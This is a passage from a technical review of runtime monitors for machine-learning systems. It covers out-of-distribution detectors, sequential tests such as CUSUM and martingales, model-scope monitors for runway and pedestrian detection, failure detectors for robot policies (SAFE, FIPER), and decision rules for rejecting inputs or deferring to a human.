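Combining monitors raises the false-alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an input only if three detectors all accept it, each with its own 5% limit on false alarms. The filter would wrongly reject up to about 14% of familiar inputs if the detectors' false alarms were independent, and up to 15% if they never coincided. Giving each detector a third of the 5% would keep the total within 5%,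 but the filter would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

To limit misses, developers need some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. In 2024, Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They combined four scores, two networks and three image sets into 24 monitors, and exposed each one to nine "threats". Three were sets of images from new classes, three were changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three were adversarial attacks. The monitors had to reject images that the network got wrong and accept those it got right, whether or not they were OOD.

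Dang and colleagues tuned each threshold in four ways, using in-distribution images alone or adding the threat the monitor would face, the eight other threats, or all nine. Thresholds tuned on the actual threat did best. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers can't expect comparable results without knowing the threat, and that earlier evaluations that assumed they knew it may be unrepresentative.

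Tuning on ID images alone worked as well as or better than adding the eight other threats, when each approach used the tuning criterion that suited it best. In an example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that a threshold suited to the mixture was wrong for the actual threat.

A popular criterion for tuning the threshold is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 experiments, it produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. Tuning with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted avoids this. Thresholds tuned this way caught more errors than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, but also raised more false alarms.

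The study relies on rankings and significance tests, so it is better evidence of which approach is best than of how much better it is. The geometric mean also ignores base rates, so it would give the same threshold whether the network was wrong on 1 image in 10 or 1 in 10,000. A developer would therefore still have to work out how many false alarms an hour that threshold would cause.

### Adding up evidence over time

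A monitor that watches a continuous stream doesn't have to decide from a single frame. It can average the last few frames in a sliding window, or keep a running total as in the cumulative sum method, CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − δ)

Here gₜ is the evidence of unfamiliarity in frame *t*, and δ is an allowance that stops the total from growing on ordinary frames. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ.

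Suppose gₜ is 1 for clear frames and 4 for foggy ones, and δ is 2. In clear weather the total stays at zero. A single odd frame with a value of 7 raises the total to 5, and it returns to zero over the next five clear frames. In fog the total rises by 2 per frame, so with τ = 10 the alarm comes after six frames, or 0.6 seconds at ten frames a second. Three odd frames in a row would also trigger the alarm. Raising τ to 20 prevents that false alarm, but detecting fog then takes 11 frames.

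Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, measured this trade-off in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, produced at 20 frames a second, and a controller used the estimate to brake. They trained the network in little or no rain. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error grew to almost 9 metres and the controlled car crashed. One of their detectors maps familiar images close to a single point, scores each new image by its distance from that point, and combines the p-values from these scores in a sliding window.

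| Window (frames) | Threshold | False alarms in 108 ordinary runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.72 s |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| 15 | 13 | 2 | 0.67 s |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.77 s |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 0.60 s |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 0.66 s |

The detector detected the rain in all 92 rainy runs at every setting. With a window of ten frames, removing the one false alarm delayed detection by 0.17 seconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels 4.5 metres. With longer windows, the detector reacted faster for the same number of false alarms, presumably because each frame needed to supply less of the evidence.

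However, zero false alarms in 108 runs is weak evidence of a low rate. If every run lasted about seven seconds, like the one that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, the ordinary runs add up to under 13 minutes. Having no false alarms in that time is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same runs.

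Some evaluations count an entire unfamiliar stretch as detected if the detector flags any frame in it. Under this rule, a detector that flagged 5% of frames at random would get credit for a 100-frame stretch more than 99% of the time. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites two studies which found that this kind of scoring makes near-random detectors look better than they are.

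### Betting against familiarity

A martingale test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream. Prinster and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and, before each input, bets that the p-value will be low. One simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. If the inputs are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the money doesn't grow on average. The probability that the money ever reaches *c* units is then at most 1/*c*, however long the stream runs.

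Suppose fog gives every frame a p-value of 0.01. Each frame multiplies the money by 1.49, so it reaches 100 units after 12 frames and a million after 35. Reducing the probability of ever raising a false alarm from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million therefore takes only 23 more frames. Because no single frame needs an extreme p-value, a low false-alarm rate requires far fewer calibration images than it would with a single-frame threshold.

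In good weather, this simple bet typically loses about 4% of its remaining money per frame. After 1,000 clear frames, so little is left that the same fog would take about 125 frames to trigger the 100-unit alarm. Practical tests spread their bets to reduce the loss.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids the problem by adding up the gains from bets started at every possible moment. It gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at least *c* inputs pass before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 100 hours at ten decisions a second, *c* is 3.6 million. The foggy frames in the example would reach that total within 36 frames, or 3.6 seconds. This delay might be acceptable early in the landing camera's approach, but not in its last two seconds.

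These guarantees assume independent p-values, but p-values from successive video frames are not independent. In the braking experiment, the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 only for frames more than nine apart, or almost half a second. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this dependence, so their false-alarm counts are experimental results without a formal guarantee.

### Thresholds that adapt

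A fixed threshold can also become outdated. In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, independent researcher Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The false-alarm rate on new but familiar data averaged 19.4%, against a target of 10%. Calibrating on held-out data that matched the new data brought the rate to 10.0%, but developers can't collect such data before conditions change.

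WATCH, the system from Prinster and colleagues, adapts to mild changes. It estimates which kinds of input have become more common, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble them, and raises an alarm only if the p-values still look wrong. In a test on medical spending data, a change in the patients made predictions slightly more reliable. WATCH avoided the unnecessary alarm that the standard martingale test raised.

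Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three data sets, and limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. WATCH took between 116 and 190 examples on average to detect the change, while a method that tracked prediction errors directly took between 537 and 803. A delay of 116 examples may be fine for a hospital model that staff can retrain, but for a system that processes ten frames a second it means almost 12 seconds. They later added an assumption missing from their original proof, and report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

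Lin and colleagues instead adjust a safety margin after every prediction. Their monitor predicts a car's path over the next five steps and how much clearance it will have beyond a minimum distance from obstacles. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than the margin. Five steps later, it compares the prediction with what happened and updates

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. The target error rate δ is 10%, and γ, the step size, is 0.005. Each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the margin. The two balance when one prediction in ten is an error.

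This method, adaptive conformal prediction, doesn't assume exchangeability. Over T steps, the changes in δₜ add up to γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of errors. Since δₜ can't fall below −γ, the share of errors is at most 10% + 21/T. That bound is loose for short runs. It allows 20.5% errors over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the two case studies, and comes within one percentage point of the target only after 2,100 steps. It also limits only the average error rate, so the errors could all occur at the same dangerous corner.

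The table shows how well the monitor predicted collisions in simulation. In the first two conditions, a small car drove through hallways with a faulty laser sensor. In the third, a race car shared the track with up to five others, after training with only one.

| Method | Noisy sensor: recall / precision | Missing laser rays: recall / precision | Five other cars: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
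| No margin | 79% / 97% | 48% / 100% | 82% / 71% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 90% / 79% | 56% / 85% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 96% / 61% | 56% / 92% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% / 79% | 94% / 76% | 98% / 59% |

With a noisy sensor or more cars, the adaptive margin caught more collisions than the fixed one but raised more false alarms. With missing rays, it caught no more than the fixed margin, and only retraining the path predictor helped. The retraining used data collected under the same fault, so the fault was no longer unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all obstacles.

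The method works because a car can soon measure how much clearance it had. A monitor that scores camera images usually gets no feedback on whether an image was unfamiliar, so some detectors learn from their own decisions. They store the inputs that look most unfamiliar and compare later ones with them. Balachandran shows that this can go wrong when a batch contains only familiar inputs, because the detector still stores the oddest of them. Similar familiar inputs then score as more unfamiliar, so it stores more of those. When 1% of inputs were OOD and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored examples were soon familiar ones, and detection got worse in all 96 settings.

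Comparing candidates with a fixed reference set stops this feedback, but it didn't improve detection over leaving the detector unchanged, and Balachandran doesn't claim that it did.

He also proves a limit on any method that adapts its threshold without labels. Suppose a monitor may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs, and the share of inputs with high scores rises from 10% to 14.5%. One possible explanation is that familiar inputs have drifted. All the high-scoring inputs are then familiar, and the monitor may flag only 10 of every 14.5. Another is that 5% of inputs are now unfamiliar and score as high as the top 10% of familiar ones, in which case the monitor should flag every high-scoring input. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a monitor that stays within its limit in the first can catch only 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unfamiliar inputs in the second. Doing better requires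 someone to check what at least some of the high-scoring inputs are.

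## Predicting the model's failures instead of unfamiliar inputs

In the fog experiment, the image detector recognised fog well but could barely identify which foggy images the network got wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that results like this come from trying to detect the wrong thing. A monitor is meant to stop wrong outputs, and an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign that the output is wrong.

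### Model scope

They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for the input *x*. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The scope is specific to one network, so it changes when developers retrain the network. Whether an image is in-distribution depends only on the training data.

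Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Combining familiar or unfamiliar inputs with right or wrong outputs gives four cases.

| Input | Output | Example | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" | Accepts | Rejects |
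| Unfamiliar | Right | The cat photograph, brightened by a factor of 4 and still labelled "cat" | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs | Rejects | Rejects |

A perfect OOD detector accepts a familiar image of a frog that the network mislabels, which is dangerous. It also rejects an unusually bright image of a cat that the network labels correctly, which makes the system less available. If an unfamiliar input belongs to a new class, the network cannot label it correctly, so rejecting it never discards a correct answer.

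It is also hard to say which inputs count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. These figures don't establish how bright a photograph must be to count as OOD. It is easier to judge whether the network's prediction is right, as long as someone knows the correct answer.

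A weakness of the definition is that it counts lucky guesses as in scope. At the highest brightness, the network was right about 38% of the time, but an aircraft designer would probably rather reject all such images than trust a monitor to pick out the ones the network gets right. Guérin and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by calling a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. This can reveal a decline over time, but it can't determine whether a single image is OOD.

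### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which collection each test image came from. They paired each of three familiar image sets with three sets of new classes, three kinds of image degradation and three adversarial attacks. Running each pairing on two networks gave 54 tests.

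On new classes, where OOD detection should do best, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors across tests. It did worse on degraded images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

Even the 93% figure is inflated, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network correctly classifies 94% of 10,000 photographs from familiar classes, making 600 errors, and then misclassifies all 10,000 photographs from new classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 photographs came from new classes, the same detector would catch 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. If a system rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, most of its errors may occur on familiar ones.

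OOD tests can also mislead a developer who is choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real ones, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, and ranked them separately by how well they detected unfamiliar images and how well they detected errors. The rankings differed. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. For methods that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the best possible one for each test, so monitors in actual use would do worse.

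Developers who want a monitor to catch errors should also build it without the training images that the model misclassifies. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and developers usually treat such images as examples of normal input too. Suppose the correctly classified images of one class have a feature between 0 and 5, and a single misclassified image has a value of 12. A box around all of them extends to 12, so the monitor also accepts everything between 5 and 12. Leaving out the misclassified images slightly raised the average share of errors caught, from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

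### Errors that nobody can label in advance

The case for OOD detection is that it needs only familiar data, so it can at least react to a situation that no one foresaw. Examples of failures are harder to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that producing failures on purpose can endanger a robot and its surroundings. They add that a robot in a complex environment can fail in so many ways that collecting labelled examples is unrealistic.

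This is a strong objection to training a monitor on examples of failure, but Guérin and colleagues don't propose that. All six of their monitors learn from the network's ordinary training data. They want to change how monitors are tested, and they recommend including unfamiliar images in the test.

Such a test is still limited because developers can count errors only on the kinds of input they thought to collect. A monitor that catches errors on blurred and brightened photographs may miss errors with other causes. Dang and colleagues found that even eight other threats were a poor guide for setting a threshold against a ninth. When an object belongs to an unknown class, every output is wrong, so detecting novelty is the same as detecting failure. It therefore makes sense to choose a monitor by the errors it catches and still keep a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

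### Three monitors for a runway detector

The landing-camera experiment, which Guérin and two of his co-authors also worked on, tests this combination. Dario and colleagues built a model-scope monitor in the style of Outside-the-Box, in addition to the rule for the aircraft's position and the image detector. They ran the training images through the network and kept the internal values for each correctly detected runway. They then grouped these values and drew a box around each group. The monitor raises an alarm if the values for a newly detected runway fall outside the boxes.

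On the test images without added degradation, the three monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the model-scope monitor raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images, compared with 15.0% for the image detector and 15.9% for the position rule.

These figures imply that 22% of the position rule's alarms were correct, compared with 21% of the image detector's and 38% of the model-scope monitor's. Random alarms would have been correct 20% of the time, because the network was wrong on 20% of the images. The position rule and the image detector were therefore hardly better than chance at finding errors, although they flagged unusual positions and unusual images as intended. Adding the model-scope monitor to the position rule caught errors in 7.4% of images, with false alarms on 20.3%. Adding the image detector instead caught no more errors and raised false alarms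 on 27.5% of images.

The result reversed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths, and the table shows three of the fifteen combinations. Each figure in the table is a share of all images.

| Test images | Network wrong | Image detector: errors caught / false alarms | Model-scope monitor: errors caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
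| No corruption | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 60.5% / 39.5% | 20.4% / 9.8% |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

Under strong noise, the model-scope monitor flagged 46% of the images that the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong, so an alarm meant the output was probably correct. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the runways the network has detected, so if the noise hides the runway completely, there may be nothing to examine.

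The image detector rejected every image with strong noise or strong brightness. This has the same effect as switching the network off, which is reasonable when most of its outputs are wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should check the image first and then use the model-scope monitor on the images that pass. This order works for damage that the image detector can recognise, but it recognised little of the medium frosted-glass blur. In that condition, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together caught errors on 11.2% of images.

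### Detecting people below an air taxi

A written operating limit can also approximate the model's scope if engineers know which conditions make the network fail. Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this in flight (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). Their application is an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on the pad. A network draws a box around each person in images from a downward-facing camera.

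The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The ODD allowed heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a fixed area of the airfield. Torens and colleagues based these limits on the available training data and on engineering judgement. They flew the drone twelve times in October 2022 and deliberately broke the limits on several flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

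Torens and colleagues recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Over all the labelled images, 74% of the network's boxes were correct, and the network found 51% of the mannequins. On the images taken within the limits, these figures were 96% and 87%.

The improvement is large, and the rule needs only ordinary flight sensors and a terrain map. But the size of the improvement depends on how often the test flights broke the limits, and an operator who already flew within them would gain nothing. The comparison also leaves out the correct detections that the monitor would have discarded.

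The remaining misses matter most for this application. The network missed 13% of the mannequins within its permitted conditions, and the written limits don't protect against those errors. It processes up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft has many chances to find each person, but someone who blends into the background in one image will often do so in the next. Because of the lower height limit, the monitor also treats the network's output as unreliable for the last 20 metres of the descent, when someone could still walk onto the pad.

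On the final flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. They measured the four image properties that Dario and colleagues later adopted. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges was at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A threshold between the two values would detect the tape every time. This result concerns unfamiliar images and doesn't establish how many people the network missed because of the blur.

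The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot. In the planned design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, and a counter shows the number rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot can still look at the camera image and judge whether anyone is there.

### Robots that go wrong gradually

Each output of a runway detector is right or wrong, but a robot arm that puts a lid on a pot makes hundreds of small movements and can fail without any one of them being clearly wrong. Its monitor therefore has to evaluate the attempt while it is in progress.

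Many such robots use a policy, a network that maps camera images and the robot's position to movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, so one network can carry out many tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, reports typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones. A detector that raised an alarm on every unfamiliar task would interrupt many attempts that were going to succeed.

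The SAFE detector instead learns from the policy's own successes and failures:

1. Developers let the robot attempt several tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark the moment at which it went wrong.
2. At each step of an attempt, the detector takes the features from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into movements.
3. A small network turns these features into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds this number to a running total, the failure score. Training pushes the score up for failed attempts and down for successful ones.
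4. The developers record the scores of further successful attempts and use conformal prediction to set a limit for each step. If new attempts resemble the recorded ones, at most a chosen share of the successful attempts will ever cross the limit.
5. When the score crosses the limit, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over.

In symbols, the score and the condition for an alarm are

sₜ = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to *t*

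sₜ > μₜ + hₜ

Here e_τ is the list of features at step τ, *g* is the small network, and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. The term μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at step *t*, and hₜ is the margin above that average.

Suppose a normal attempt adds 0.1 to the score at each step and the margin is always 4, so the limit is 7 at step 30 and 14 at step 100. A robot drops the lid at step 30, when its score is 3, and each later step adds 0.8. The score crosses the moving limit at step 36. If tasks can last 100 steps, a fixed limit would have to be 14 to allow for the longest successful attempts, and the alarm would come at step 44.

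A second version of the detector replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both versions add less than a millisecond to each decision.

### SAFE in simulation

The simulated tests used four combinations of policy and simulator. For each one, the developers held back some tasks, such as three out of ten, and trained the detector on the rest. The AUROC here measures how well the detector's scores separate failed attempts from successful ones.

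On new attempts at the training tasks, the running-total version averaged 81.4% and the LSTM version 82.3%. The best alternative, which compared the features with their nearest neighbours among earlier successes and failures, reached 81.3%. On tasks that were not in the detectors' training data, the two versions of SAFE reached 78.0% and 77.0%, and the nearest-neighbour method 73.9%. Training a network on failures therefore gave a small advantage on familiar tasks and a somewhat larger one on new tasks. Methods based on the probabilities the policy assigned to its own outputs did worst, scoring 62% or less on new tasks.

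One of the simulators ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed attempts always last longer than successful ones. A detector that only counted seconds would have had a perfect result. To prevent this, the developers cut every attempt at a given task to the number of steps in the shortest one.

### SAFE on a real robot arm

The real-world test used a robot arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and placing a marker in a cup. The developers collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each task and held back three tasks at a time. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five choices of held-back tasks.

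| Detector | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean distance) | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.5 | 53.9 |

On new tasks, even the best detector gave the successful attempt a higher failure score than the failed one in more than a third of pairs. It beat the nearest-neighbour method by about 4 points, but the results of both varied by 5 or 6 points depending on the choice of tasks.

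The policy's features suggest why real tasks were harder. In simulation, one policy often failed the same way, by moving the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view, and its features during failures clustered together across tasks. On the real arm, *SAFE* found no such clear separation between failures and successes, perhaps because the tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common. A detector trained on failures works best when new failures resemble earlier ones, so the objection about unforeseen errors still applies.

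### FIPER: learning from successes alone

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER, a detector that can be trained without failed attempts. They used 50 successful attempts per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots. FIPER checks for unfamiliar observations and for indecision, and raises an alarm only if both scores have been high over a short window of recent steps.

The first check, random network distillation, uses a network with fixed random weights. Developers train a second network to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful attempts. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations because the second network was not trained on them.

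For the second check, the policy proposes many possible sequences of movements for the same observation, and FIPER measures how scattered they are by computing their entropy. Entropy suits this better than variance because a task may have several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1. If half of its proposals go each way, the variance is 1. If an uncertain policy spreads its proposals evenly between −1 and +1, the variance is only 0.33, although many of the proposals hit the obstacle. When the range is divided into eight equal bins, the first policy has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has 3 bits, so entropy correctly ranks the second as more uncertain.

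Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, and provoked failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the position of the chair. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed attempts that were flagged and the share of successful attempts that were not, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the average time of the alarm in failed attempts as a share of the time allowed for the task.

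| Task | Setting | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Simulation | 66% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 73% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Simulation | 71% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Real robot | 85% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair | Real robot | 96% | 27% |

FIPER did better on real tasks than in simulation, whereas SAFE did worse on new tasks outside simulation. This difference is weak evidence about the detectors themselves, because FIPER had successful examples of every task it was tested on, and only two of those tasks were real. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type for each method they compared according to what worked best across all five tasks, so the results on a sixth could be lower.

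An unfamiliar observation by itself was a poor reason to interrupt the robot. With the settings used in the table, FIPER required both signals before raising an alarm, and it caught 91% of failures while letting 65% of successful attempts finish without an alarm. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but let only 5% of successful attempts finish without one.

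### Data, new tasks and warning time

The two detectors suit different robots. SAFE needs failed attempts, which do little harm when an arm drops a marker but are unacceptable when a vehicle hits someone. However, it can monitor a new task without new data. FIPER needs no failed attempts, but it does need successful attempts at each task, and Römer and colleagues tested it only on policies that perform a single task.

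The *SAFE* tests included random network distillation, the method FIPER uses for its first check. On new tasks, it averaged 66.0% in simulation and 45.8%, slightly worse than chance, on the real arm. This is only indirect evidence of how FIPER's check might cope with new tasks, because the version tested, unlike Römer and colleagues', also used failed attempts and had no check for indecision.

Both methods can give a warning well before an attempt ends. To judge SAFE, a person watched videos of failed attempts in simulation and marked when someone should have stepped in. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. But the instructions favoured SAFE by having the annotator wait until the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had repeated a grasp several times. Attempts that ran out of time counted as failing at the end.

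With one policy, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved, so these flags must have been based on the task or the starting scene. Such early warnings are useful, but they are closer to predicting that a task is hard than to detecting a mistake.

Römer and colleagues evaluated FIPER with a measure that combines accuracy and speed, giving more credit to earlier alarms. FIPER averaged 0.65, and the best of the four older methods averaged 0.60. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.50, as would one that raised an alarm at the first step of every attempt, so FIPER's improvement over having no detector is modest when speed is included.

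Getting some of these early warnings also means accepting false alarms. The thresholds behind FIPER's best results have no conformal guarantee, and they interrupted 35% of successful attempts. Thresholds with the guarantee reduced this to 16%, but they caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through the time allowed instead of 30%. Even 16% is above the limits of 1–10% that Römer and colleagues set. The guarantee covers only successful attempts under familiar conditions, and their tests included some with altered objects and positions.

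SAFE had the same difficulty. It set its limits on training tasks and applied them to new ones, and on three of the five benchmarks it raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed. Collecting successful attempts at each new task and recalibrating on them would restore the guarantee, but SAFE would then lose much of its advantage over FIPER.

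## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

At its best settings, FIPER interrupted 35% of successful attempts. Whether that is too many depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a failure. Decision theory turns this comparison into a threshold and determines whether an alarm should lead to a question or a stop.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the most probable class has probability p_max, then

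expected cost of answering = 1 − p_max

expected cost of rejecting = c

The classifier should therefore reject the input whenever p_max ≤ 1 − c. This rule minimizes the overall expected loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss for each input.

With two classes and a rejection cost of *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the probabilities have to be accurate only near the threshold. The rejection cost can also depend on the input, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with *c*(*x*) in place of *c*.

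### Adding a third action

A rejection can mean asking a human or stopping, and the two have different costs. Suppose a wrong action costs 100 and a question takes up human time worth 2. The human answers wrongly 3% of the time. Stopping costs 8 because the task remains undone. If *p* is the probability that the system's own action is wrong, the expected costs are

acting = 100p

asking = 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5

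stopping = 8

The system should act if the probability of error, *p*, is below 5% and ask if it is above. Asking is better than stopping unless the delay while the human replies adds more than 3 to the expected loss from asking. In that case, the system should act if *p* is below 8% and stop if it is above. A slow human therefore justifies the system in taking some risks that it would otherwise have referred to the human.

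| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of stopping | Act if *p* is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 8 | 5% | Ask |
| Delay adds 4 | 9 | 8 | 8% | Stop |
| Human errs 10% of the time | 12 | 8 | 8% | Stop |
| Delay adds 4, stopping is dangerous | 9 | 30 | 9% | Ask |

Each row uses only two of the three actions. If the losses from asking and stopping are fixed, the same one always has the smaller loss, whatever the value of *p*. A system needs all three actions only if those losses change from one situation to the next, as they do for a car that is sometimes in fast traffic and sometimes in an empty car park. The system's designers then have to estimate these losses as well as the model's uncertainty.

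### Estimating the error probability

Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors. Such errors are likely on unfamiliar inputs. If a network estimates a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 60%, the system acts with an expected loss of 60, when asking a human would have meant a loss of 5.

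*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot work out the right answer for an input, from novelty rejection, where the input is unfamiliar. A filter placed in front of a model typically handles only novelty, because it doesn't use the model's output.

Both reasons can enter the same calculation. Suppose a network errs on 1% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and *u* is the probability that the current input is unfamiliar. Then

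p = 0.01(1 − u) + 0.60u

If *u* = 5%, the error probability is about 4% and the system should act. If *u* = 10%, the error probability rises to 6.9% and the system should ask. The break-even value of *u* is about 6.8%, so asking can be worthwhile even when the input is very probably familiar. Obtaining *u* is difficult because turning a detector's score into a probability requires examples of unfamiliar inputs and an estimate of how common they are.

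### Selective prediction

Developers who can't quantify the harm of errors can still measure the trade-off between answering more inputs and making fewer errors. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Developers get the risk-coverage curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting selective risk against coverage.

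The table shows an invented model that makes 100 errors on 1,000 test inputs. The last column uses the penalties from the original example, 100 per error and 5 per question.

| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Error rate on the inputs added since the row above | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 14 | 2% | 4.5% | 2,900 |
| 80% | 32 | 4% | 18% | 4,200 |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 34% | 10,000 |

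A confidence score that ranked the inputs perfectly would keep the risk at zero up to 90% coverage, and a random one would leave it at about 10% throughout. The 5% limit from the example applies to each input, so an average risk below 5% isn't enough. In the table, the selective risk at 80% coverage is 4%, but the last 100 inputs added have an error rate of 18%, and it would have been much better to ask about them.

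Like other test results, a risk-coverage curve is no guide to conditions that the test set left out, such as fog.

### Learning to defer

The example assumed that the human errs equally often on every input. A confidence threshold hands over the cases that are hard for the model, but some of those may be even harder for the human. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on one kind of scan and the human 60%, while on another kind the model is right 90% of the time and the human 99%. A threshold of 80% hands over the first kind and keeps the second. The model should instead keep the first kind and, if asking the human takes little time and effort, hand over the second.

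*Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed training the model with the human's decisions taken into account, an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a practical way to do it that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. The classifier has one extra output, D, for "defer". For a training case with correct label *y* and human decision *m*, the loss is

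−log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_D

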